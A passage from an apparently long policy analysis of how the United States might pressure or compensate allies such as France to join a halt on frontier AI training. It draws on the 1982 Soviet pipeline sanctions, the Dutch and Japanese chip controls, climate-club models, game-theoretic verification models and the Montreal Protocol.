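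Washington showed in June 2026 that it could immediately cut off access to American models. Doing so again would not stop a foreign training run, though the laboratory running it might lose tools it uses to write code. Much of the harm would fall on hospitals, banks and the American companies that sell the models. FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) argues that American laboratories learned more from the June ban than Europe did, because their valuations assume that they can sell everywhere.

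Tariffs affect a laboratory only through its government. French companies sell roughly €50 billion of goods a year to the United States. A new tariff would have to be 32% to cost them €4 billion in six months, assuming they absorbed half of it and sold as much as before. The threat of a tariff can work much faster than the tariff. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But in January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland and withdrew the threat four days later without getting the territory. Obeying a halt order would be a larger concession for an ally than dropping a tax on technology companies, but a smaller one than giving up territory.

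An alliance leader can also change an ally's policy by threatening to withdraw military protection, without actually removing any troops. In 1975 South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States, which kept about 40,000 troops in the country, warned that the purchase would put the whole relationship at risk, and Seoul cancelled it in January 1976. This is probably the closest precedent for an ally giving up a dangerous technology at the leader's request. But the plant did not exist yet, and South Korea had a hostile neighbour. A threat to leave NATO over Mistral's training runs would be hard to believe, since the United States would lose bases and influence across Europe.

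### The Soviet gas pipeline

In 1982 the US government tried to make companies in allied countries obey an American order, and those countries' governments told the companies not to comply. The dispute was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the Reagan administration feared Europe would depend on Soviet gas and Moscow would spend the income on Western technology. European governments wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil, and equipment sales worth perhaps $10–15 billion would help their struggling industries.

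European companies were to supply the compressors that push gas through the pipeline, but the rotor, a crucial part, relied on General Electric patents. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and General Electric lost an order worth $175 million. A French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American licences. He said the aim was reconciliation in Poland (Reagan Library, 1982).

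The foreign ministers of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, said within days that the extension violated international law. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised to stick to the contracts. On 22 July France ordered its companies to honour theirs, and two days later Italy announced that its contracts would stand. In early August Britain used its blocking statute to order four companies to deliver.

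Dresser France received conflicting orders. Its American parent told it to stop work on 21 compressors, and the French government requisitioned its services under a 1959 law. In late August a freighter left Le Havre with three of the compressors. The US government then barred Dresser France and another French supplier, Creusot-Loire, from receiving any American goods, services or technology.

Within about a week, four senior officials had advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and the administration decided to block only oil and gas equipment. It imposed this milder penalty on Italian, British and German companies as each made its deliveries. A Dresser executive said the restrictions would not affect the pipeline order. The administration expected the embargo to delay the pipeline by up to two years, but Ed Hewett of the Brookings Institution told Congress that significant delays were unlikely.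 By September a Leningrad factory had assembled its own turbine.

Reagan lifted the measures on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. The day before, in *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), he had called the accompanying agreement a victory for the Western alliance. The allies had agreed to work out joint policies on alternatives to further Soviet gas contracts, on high-technology exports and on credit. Reagan also asked all the capitals to present the agreement in the same way, but France said publicly that it was not a party to it. The pressure had led the allies to agree to work on future policy but not to cancel their existing contracts, and Soviet gas was flowing through the pipeline by 1984.

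### Dutch and Japanese chip controls

Forty years later, the United States persuaded two allies to restrict some of their most valuable exports, though it took most of a year. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the decision to act alone a major gamble. China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but with Dutch or Japanese help it might have needed only a year or two.

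| Date | Step | Time since the American controls |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2023 | The three governments reach an understanding | Nearly 4 months |
| 8 March 2023 | The Netherlands announces controls | 5 months |
| 31 March 2023 | Japan announces controls | Nearly 6 months |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's controls take effect | 9½ months |
| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch controls take effect | Nearly 11 months |
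| 7 September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its controls | 23 months |

The American rules covered 11 types of machine used only for advanced chips, along with older equipment going to advanced factories. The Netherlands had already stopped licensing exports of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China in 2019. Its 2023 order required a licence for some deep-ultraviolet machines, which are the next most capable, and for certain other equipment. Japan required licences for 23 types of machine, including tools for cleaning wafers and depositing thin layers on them.

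The allies worried about their own companies. TechSpot's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China* attributes part of the delay to concern about ASML and its Japanese counterparts, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Washington accommodated the allies by keeping the understanding secret, which may have reduced the risk of Chinese retaliation, and by letting each government write its own rules. AP's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September* reports that the Dutch described theirs as "country neutral". The companies also had months to prepare, and Silicon UK's *Japan, Netherlands ‘Join US China Chip Sanctions’* quotes ASML as expecting no material effect on its 2023 forecasts. When Washington extended its own rules to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

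Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. This loss was tolerable for a policy meant to hold China back for many years, but a six-month AI halt would have ended before either ally's controls took effect.

The 2024 extension shows how an ally can replace a foreign order with one of its own. In October 2023 Washington had claimed authority over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. The Dutch government then added these machines to its own export control list, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences. American pressure had helped to produce the Dutch order, but Dutch officials could interpret and lift it. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024), the trade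 minister, Reinette Klever, justified the decision by citing the growing security risks of exporting such equipment.

### Why the second effort did better

The most important difference was that in 2022 the United States gave up its own companies' sales before asking others to do the same. CSIS explains that it did this partly to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. In 1982 General Electric lost an order, but American farmers kept selling grain. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, argues that this unwillingness to bear the costs destroyed Washington's credibility and doomed the sanctions.

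The 1982 order also broke contracts that companies had already signed, and it required European firms to obey a foreign law on their own soil. The chip controls mainly affected future sales and left the decision to the Dutch and Japanese governments. An AI halt would resemble the pipeline case in interrupting contracts and work already under way. But if allies mirrored the halt, their firms would be obeying domestic law, not a foreign one.

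The Dutch government had its own reasons for restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. It wanted to keep its technology out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence and preserve the Dutch lead, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. The last aim made the controls easier to accept than an AI halt would be, since ASML could keep its lead by withholding machines from China, whereas a halt would make Mistral stop trying to catch up. In 1982 the Europeans did not accept that the Soviet pipeline was dangerous, and the American aim was unclear. Henry Reuss, who chaired a congressional hearing that September, saw no criteria for lifting the sanctions, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* (1982).

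The number of potential suppliers mattered too. General Electric's rotors were useful, but the Soviet Union could build weaker turbines and use more of them. Pipelaying machines also had substitutes. Japan let Komatsu sell the Soviet Union equipment similar to what the American company Caterpillar could no longer supply. In 2023 Washington needed the cooperation of only a few governments, because Dutch and Japanese companies made almost all the world's lithography machines. An AI halt falls between these two cases. Few countries have frontier laboratories, but a chip that has left the factory can train a model almost anywhere.

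### What research finds about pressure on allies

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) argues that economic threats often work better on friends than on enemies. A state that gives in to an enemy loses what is in dispute and weakens its position in the next dispute. Between allies, future conflicts seem less likely, so the target mainly compares what it would lose immediately by giving in with what it would lose by holding out. Drezner contrasts Iraq, which kept Kuwait in 1990 despite sanctions that cost it about half its national product, with Israel, which agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlements in return for $10 billion in American loan guarantees.

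The same expectation makes leaders reluctant to threaten allies. In Drezner's model, they make threats only when a deadlock would hurt the ally much more than it would hurt them. This may be one reason the pipeline threat went badly. European governments faced large industrial losses if they obeyed, but full penalties would also have hurt American parent companies and suppliers.

Drezner's argument is less reassuring about a halt order than about a loan guarantee, because a halt affects how the two countries will compete in future. If the ally in the base case thinks that yielding now would invite further demands worth 3, it would need an S of 7 instead of 4. If the alliance leader has recently threatened tariffs over territory, allies may have lost some of the trust that the model's prediction depends on.

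The political scientist Lisa Martin, in *Coercive cooperation* (1992), studied how leading states get others to join sanctions, using 99 cases since 1945 and four detailed histories, one of them the pipeline dispute. Cooperation depended mainly on whether others believed the leader's threats and promises. Heavy costs to the leader and the involvement of an international institution made these more believable. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* explains that both make it more politically damaging, at home and abroad, for the leader to break its word.

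The chip controls support the first finding better than the second. The three governments worked outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for such exports, because it needs consensus and Russia could veto any change. An institution may matter more when many countries must join, because the leader cannot then reassure each of them privately. In an AI halt, the United States would take on an equivalent heavy loss by stopping the leading American laboratories before threatening anyone else.

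### Penalties for staying outside a club

Economists have calculated how large a penalty must be to prevent free-riding. In the earlier model of ten identical states, a state that left a coalition of four or more always gained 5. A penalty just above 5 on every outsider would therefore keep all ten in the agreement, if the members were willing to impose it.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested this idea for climate policy with a model of 15 regions. Members of a club adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join other rich countries in a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton. The figures are annual gains in billions of dollars, at 2011 prices:

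| Tariff on non-members | If the United States joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

A small tariff reverses the decision. The United States avoids a $15.6 billion penalty, but more of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains on trade by taxing those still outside. That gain disappears if everyone joins.

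Nordhaus ran the model for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined. At prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, it took about 5%. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. At medium tariffs, a $100 target led to a lower worldwide carbon price than a $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

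The last result may matter most for a halt, because a leader that demands an end to all frontier work might get less restraint than one that asks allies to stop only the largest training runs. Canada and the EU joined the club in more than 80% of the cases with a tariff, Japan in 73% and India in 53%, so the same penalty would not affect every ally equally.

The model also assumes that outsiders never retaliate, which is unrealistic for a trading power the size of the EU. In addition, the model describes yearly emissions, which a country can cut gradually over decades. Tariffs that eventually bring an ally into a carbon agreement might work too slowly to stop a training run.

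### How pressure can backfire

A threat can reduce the ally's own willingness to stop. Suppose the leader offers the 4 that the base-case ally needs, but the threat makes the ally more suspicious and its estimate of the danger falls from 2% to 1.5%. The expected benefit of stopping then drops from 6 to 4.5, and S would have to be 5.5. If the threat also convinces the ally that it needs its own AI industry, as the June ban did for several governments, and G rises by 1, S would have to be 6.5. Increasing the penalty could therefore bring the ally no closer to agreement.

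It would be fairly reasonable for an ally to be suspicious of a leader that makes threats before sharing evidence, because a government with strong evidence of danger could share it first. The suspicion should be weaker if the leader has already made sacrifices that show it is sincere.

An alliance leader can also more easily pressure a government into issuing an order than into enforcing it. An unwilling government could mirror the halt but grant generous exemptions, hire too few inspectors and never search rented data centres. South Korea, for example, continued some related nuclear research for a time after cancelling the French plant. If a reluctant ally's order removed only 10% of the risk instead of 30%, the leader would have strained relations with a threat and achieved only a third of the possible risk reduction.

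Threats can also turn a technical question into one about sovereignty. Margaret Thatcher was probably Reagan's closest partner in Europe, yet the British government ordered companies to defy the embargo. A French or German leader who privately thought a halt was sensible might find it hard to announce one the week after an American ultimatum. Washington could avoid some of this by keeping its demands quiet, as it did with the Dutch, but a halt that closed a national company's main project would be much harder to hide than a change in export licences.

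### What allies can threaten in return

Allies also control things the leader needs. The Netherlands could withhold ASML machines or the engineers who service them, and Japan could restrict chipmaking chemicals. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use their leverage over the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead of China. An ally could also threaten to relax its controls on sales to China, which would undermine both the halt and American strategy.

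These threats have the same weakness as American chip bans. Machines already delivered keep working, so a Dutch export ban would not immediately shut an American chip factory, although losing spare parts and servicing could reduce its output within months. A United States that had halted frontier training would also need new chips less urgently. Dutch pressure would probably be stronger in a long halt, when Washington was thinking about how quickly its industry could restart.

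Allies that host American facilities could act faster. The Gulf states could restrict power to American-owned data centres, though this would damage their reputation with other investors. Britain could share less intelligence or limit American use of its bases, but it also relies on American intelligence. The EU's law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023, allows it to restrict a coercing country's trade, services and access to public contracts. The Commission may take up to four months to investigate, and the member states must then agree that coercion has occurred.

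So far, dependence on the United States has mostly pushed allies away from regulating AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons for the EU's retreat from safety rules, and says Britain has concentrated on attracting American investment. If Washington came to support a halt, the same dependence could push allies to join it. But Chatham House describes the Western alliance as increasingly a set of economic bargains, and allies that see it that way will probably want something in return for cooperating.

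### Could middle powers press the superpowers?

A 2025 proposal would reverse the usual direction of pressure. Middle powers, which cannot win a race to superintelligence, would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from building it. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, penalties would rise in steps to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would act together so that the target could not easily punish them one at a time.

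The proposal would add this pressure to an existing plan for verifying a halt. That plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research. It describes these measures as technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but notes that the political will does not yet exist.

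The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together would easily meet the first condition, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries to join. Many of these countries have little frontier AI to stop, and they hope to gain from using it.

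The mirroring condition gives a rough estimate of how much pressure it would take to make the United States halt. In the earlier example, the United States loses 10 by halting and removes 60% of its risk. If it put the danger at 1%, the halt would be worth 6 to it, so an S of 4 would be enough. As a share of the economy, €4 billion for France corresponds to about $40 billion for the United States, which a large trading coalition could plausibly threaten. If Washington put the danger close to zero, as Trump's remarks suggest, the figure would approach $100 billion.

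American retaliation would make the agreement much harder to maintain. Several likely members depend on the United States for defence and cloud services, and Washington could offer to exempt any that left. Members would also have to persuade both the United States and China, since each would want proof that the other was stopping. Timing is critical under the proposal, because a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses to get there first. Restrictions on chips and lithography machines would therefore have to begin years before the final stage of development.

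## Reciprocal commitments and compensation

An ally that would resist a threat may still accept a bargain. Depending on why an ally refuses, the issuing state can promise to stop and restart at the same time as its allies, pay for computers that stand idle, share the models that remain in use, or let allies help decide when the halt ends.

### What each promise changes

The issuing state can reduce G, the ally's gain from continuing while others stop, by making its own halt conditional. Suppose it plans to stop for six months but will resume after three if the ally has not joined. If each month of catching up is worth one unit to the ally, it can gain only 3 units by refusing, instead of 6. A shared restart date also protects an ally that joins, since no competitor can resume training while the ally's laboratories are still waiting. However, a conditional halt is a weaker signal of sincerity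 than an unconditional one.

Payment for idle compute offsets part of C, and access to the issuing state's safe models raises S. The table adds the promises to the base case one at a time, using invented values.

| Promise added | What changes | Threshold p* | Obstacle that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10/300 ≈ 3.3% | All of them |
| Conditional halt and joint restart | G falls from 6 to 3 | 7/300 ≈ 2.3% | Projects in countries outside the bargain |
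| Payment for idle compute | C falls from 4 to 2 | 5/300 ≈ 1.7% | The wish for an AI industry at home |
| Access to safe models | S rises from 0 to 1 | 4/300 ≈ 1.3% | Dependence on a foreign supplier |
| Joint decision on ending the halt | p may rise | 4/300 ≈ 1.3% | The costs of stopping |

This ally puts the danger at 2%. It would refuse if it got only one of the first three promises, but it would accept the conditional halt together with either the payment or the access.

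Requiring both governments to agree before ending the halt would make the ally trust the order more, without reducing what it loses by halting. In the earlier example, an ally that saw a 30% chance of a halt for advantage alone put the danger at 2.5%, below its threshold of 3.3%. But a government that wanted to protect its lead would find a halt less useful if it could not end it alone when its next system was ready. If sharing the decision cut the 30% to 15%, the ally would put the danger at 4% and join without any payment. However, either government could also block a restart after the danger had passed.

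None of these promises gives the ally a legal power it lacks. For example, the European Commission could not order Mistral to stop training, however much money Washington offered.

Joint restarts have so far only been proposed. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. This might appeal to allies that fear a halt would freeze the current ranking of countries in AI.

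*The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation that wrote the draft agreement on superintelligence, argues for planning the end of a halt while it is still in force. It compares a halt to wartime alliances between rivals, and points out that the Allies designed the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods while they were still fighting. MIRI accepts that the threat from AI is less clear than the enemy was to those governments.

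### Who pays, and for what

Compensation works only if the ally's stop is worth at least as much to the issuing state as the payment the ally needs. In the base case, the ally needs a payment of 4 to join. If the issuing state sees the same danger and values the loss equally, it also values the ally's stop at 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 6, so any payment between 4 and 6 leaves both better off. If the ally's stop removed only 5% of the risk, the ally would need 9 and the issuing state would offer at most 1. An issuing state would probably face that gap with many of its smaller allies.

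Data centres could stay in use during a halt on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let owners keep their chips and run existing models on them under inspection. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables could hinder training while still letting owners run existing models. Governments could also buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved theirs to monitored sites.

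Paying companies for idle chips could encourage them to buy more chips. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, chemical factories similarly earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants, and some seem to have produced more of the gas to earn more credits. A government could avoid this problem by paying only for chips that companies owned before the negotiations began.

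### Why cooperation depends on the future

Governments that agree to stop together may each be tempted to break the agreement. Game theorists study this problem with a game that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, a government gets T if it continues alone, R if both stop and P if both continue. It values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. If either government breaks the agreement, both continue in every later round.

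A government that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is that gain plus the loss in each later round. With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the threshold is 4/8 = 0.5. For a government with a δ of 0.9, well above the threshold, restraint is worth 60 and cheating only 28.

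AI could shorten the future that this calculation relies on. If there is an even chance that AI settles the contest for good before the next round, the weight on later rounds falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the 0.5 threshold. Restraint is then worth 10.9 and cheating 11.6, so the agreement fails even though the payoffs in each round have not changed.

The example assumes that the contest is as likely to end during a halt as during a race. That might be true if secret projects or other countries carried on. If the halt stopped progress everywhere, restraint would be worth 60 again, and cheating would be the better choice only if T exceeded 58. A government's willingness to hold back therefore depends heavily on whether it believes everyone else has stopped. The threat to race forever is also hard to believe, for the reason Barrett gave about renegotiation.

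### Linking AI to trade and defence

Trade and defence ties can restore some of the lost weight, because countries will probably still need each other's markets and armies whoever leads in AI. Suppose a government that broke the AI agreement would also lose x from these ties in every later round. If it still weights each round of trade and defence at 0.9 times the round before, the losses add up to 9x. In the example, restraint was worth about 0.7 less than breaking the agreement, so an x of 0.08 would be enough to sustain the agreement. If AI were as likely to end the value of trade and defence ties as that of the AI agreement, x would have to be about 0.9.

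In 2004 the European Union linked Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization to its ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol could take effect only after industrial countries accounting for at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States had refused, so Russia's ratification was necessary. In May the EU agreed to terms for Russia's WTO entry, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November. It gave up little by doing so, because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry and the treaty required no further cuts. A country with a frontier AI laboratory would want more in return for halting its work.

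Linking a halt to trade or defence cooperation also puts that cooperation at risk. A dispute over an undeclared data centre could hold up a trade deal or an arms delivery.

### How verification makes an agreement more stable

Inspection reduces what a cheat can gain before others respond. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on AI chips with built-in devices that prove how the chips have been used, argue that this could make an agreement between two rival blocs stable. They value continued cooperation at 1, and both a catastrophe and defeat in the race at 0. A state keeps to the agreement if

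V × (1 − d) × w < 1

where V is the value of winning, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, cheating pays only if w is above 74%. Quick detection keeps w close to 50%, because the other side can resume its own work almost at once. The result is sensitive to ambition: if V is 2, the limit falls to 56%.

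Aarne and Petrie think chips that report their use would probably support a more stable agreement than chips that block forbidden work. A state that got around the blocks could race while its rivals' chips were still locked. But an agreement based on reports could collapse very quickly, since every member would still have chips ready for forbidden work.

A country that is far ahead is harder to recruit. If its chance of winning is 80%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. Its rivals would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08, or persuade it that a race is more dangerous than it thinks.

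The assumption that defeat is as bad as a catastrophe is too strong between allies. If France valued an American victory at 0.5, cheating would pay only if its chance of winning (w) exceeded 61%, down from 74%. Mistral's chance of beating every American laboratory is surely lower than that, so France would have no reason to cheat in this model. Its real temptation is to win customers and independence, which the model leaves out.

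Inspectors may not detect cheating quickly enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most ways of checking an AI agreement still needed years of research, but they thought inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres and counting chips if governments let them in.

### Why a long halt becomes harder to police

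Chips can keep accumulating during a halt, which gives any government that cheats a faster start. Gan's November 2026 paper examines how long an agreement can survive this. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind both pause. The follower normally advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so a follower that secretly resumed work would take 12 months to catch up with the paused leader.

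If compute doubles every six months during the pause, as Gan assumes, a follower that cheats after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The leader appears to be just as far ahead as before, but has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

The two countries must decide whether inspection is worth its cost. Before that cost, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't stopped in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that discovers cheating can credibly threaten to restart its own work, because racing gives it 1 and waiting gives it only 0.6. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5, the same as keeping to the pause.

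Reaching 32% takes more inspection when catching up takes less time. Each country gains 1.5 from a shared pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for inspection. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys enough inspection only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9 of the pause, catching up takes less time than that.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
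|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period modelled |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, with inspection | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Equal safety research makes the agreement easier to sustain because a safer pause is more worth keeping to. More compute for the follower makes the agreement harder to sustain because the follower's own research, unlike its copying, does not slow as the gap closes. The follower in the main example has little research capacity, equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's compute. An agreement with a small allied laboratory therefore looks easier to sustain than one with a well-equipped rival.

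The dates are given to a tenth of a month but are much less certain than that, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of inspection without data to measure them. The main example assumes a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the 80% chance used in the paper's own simulation, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to race isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. At 28%, cooperation gains so little that the agreement fails within days. Mutual racing also remains a possible outcome whenever cooperation could work.

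A 32% chance of discovery may deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a reckless government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's scenario would also last far longer than any agreement in the table.

Limiting the supply of new chips would slow the loss of response time. The draft agreement on superintelligence would let its governing council cap annual chip production for this reason. A cap would shift part of the cost to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea and to their suppliers in the Netherlands and Japan. All four governments would want compensation too.

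### Inducements and sanctions in the draft agreement

The draft agreement rewards membership mainly with access to hardware. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. MIRI also proposes shared use of members' computing clusters for beneficial applications, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Members would fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, partly to make it more expensive for other states to hire them. They would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

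Penalties would increase if a country continued dangerous work. The council could require extra monitoring, make a member hand over chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a project aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

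Membership would be more attractive to a country that wants to use AI than to one that wants to build it. An ally without a frontier laboratory would keep its access to chips and existing models and give up little. France would have to end Mistral's frontier training, possibly for decades, because the draft suggests lifting the halt only after safety research has a years-long record of success. A payment of 2 for every six months would total 40 over a decade. The Netherlands would also need the council's approval for each sale of chipmaking machines, even to another member, in case the buyer later left the agreement.

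The draft does little to reduce an ally's suspicion. Its council would begin with only the United States and China, both of which would have to agree to any amendment. Other members could recommend changes but not vote on them. The council could admit more countries, and a seat might be the easiest inducement for the United States and China to offer France or Japan.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, used most of these methods successfully. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998, and governments later tightened the requirement to a complete phase-out. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

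The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. A minimum-participation clause like this helps an ally that would stop if it were sure the others would too. In the assurance game described earlier, the ally had to think it at least 50% likely that all the others would stop. With the clause, it can sign without making that guess, because its order binds nobody until enough others have signed. The clause does not prevent free-riding by countries whose participation is unnecessary, which is the problem that keeps stable coalitions small.

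A two-thirds rule would be too low for an AI agreement, because the United States has received about 72% of the compute added since 2022 and an American order alone would satisfy it. China has about 10%, so only a threshold above 90% would guarantee its participation. But a high threshold also lets a few countries block everyone else. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has still not taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 named states.

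The Montreal Protocol's trade limits made it unattractive to stay outside the treaty. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These rules also kept producers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. Non-members were exempt if they could show they were following the treaty's limits. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and the trade limits were probably one reason.

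The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and a fund created in 1990 paid their added costs of switching to other chemicals. India and China had refused to join without such help. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if both joined, and by 1992 both had. Richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the recipients help decide how to spend the money.

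Substitutes made these commitments affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer and a developer of substitutes, announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. Customers could still buy refrigerators, and many manufacturers could keep their factories and change only some of the equipment.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI development would be harder to replace than CFCs were. During a halt, existing models and specialised systems, such as those used to discover drugs, could satisfy many customers. But they would not give a government the military or economic lead it hoped to get from a more capable model, or give Mistral a way to catch up. By contrast, nobody expected a country that kept making CFCs to dominate the others.

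Protecting the ozone layer was also a much better bargain for each country. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country made the cuts, they would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, more than 60 times the cost. For the ally in the base case, the benefit of stopping is only 0.6 times the cost, so an agreement would have to change the ally's decision, not just reassure an ally that already wanted to stop.

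Compensation would also be more expensive than it was for ozone. The ozone fund received about $4 billion in its first three decades and shared it among more than 100 countries. In the French example, C alone is €4 billion for one country over six months. The fund could estimate what it cost to convert a factory, whereas France and the United States would struggle to agree on the value of Mistral's lost chance to catch up.

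Trade limits might work better for AI in one respect, because fewer companies can make advanced chips than could make CFCs. But like other chip bans they would take effect slowly, and they could not stop copied models.

Cheating on the ozone treaty was also easier to discover from abroad. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and air measurements in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The ozone layer could tolerate a delay of several years, but in Gan's example a secret AI project needs at most 12 months to catch up with the leader.
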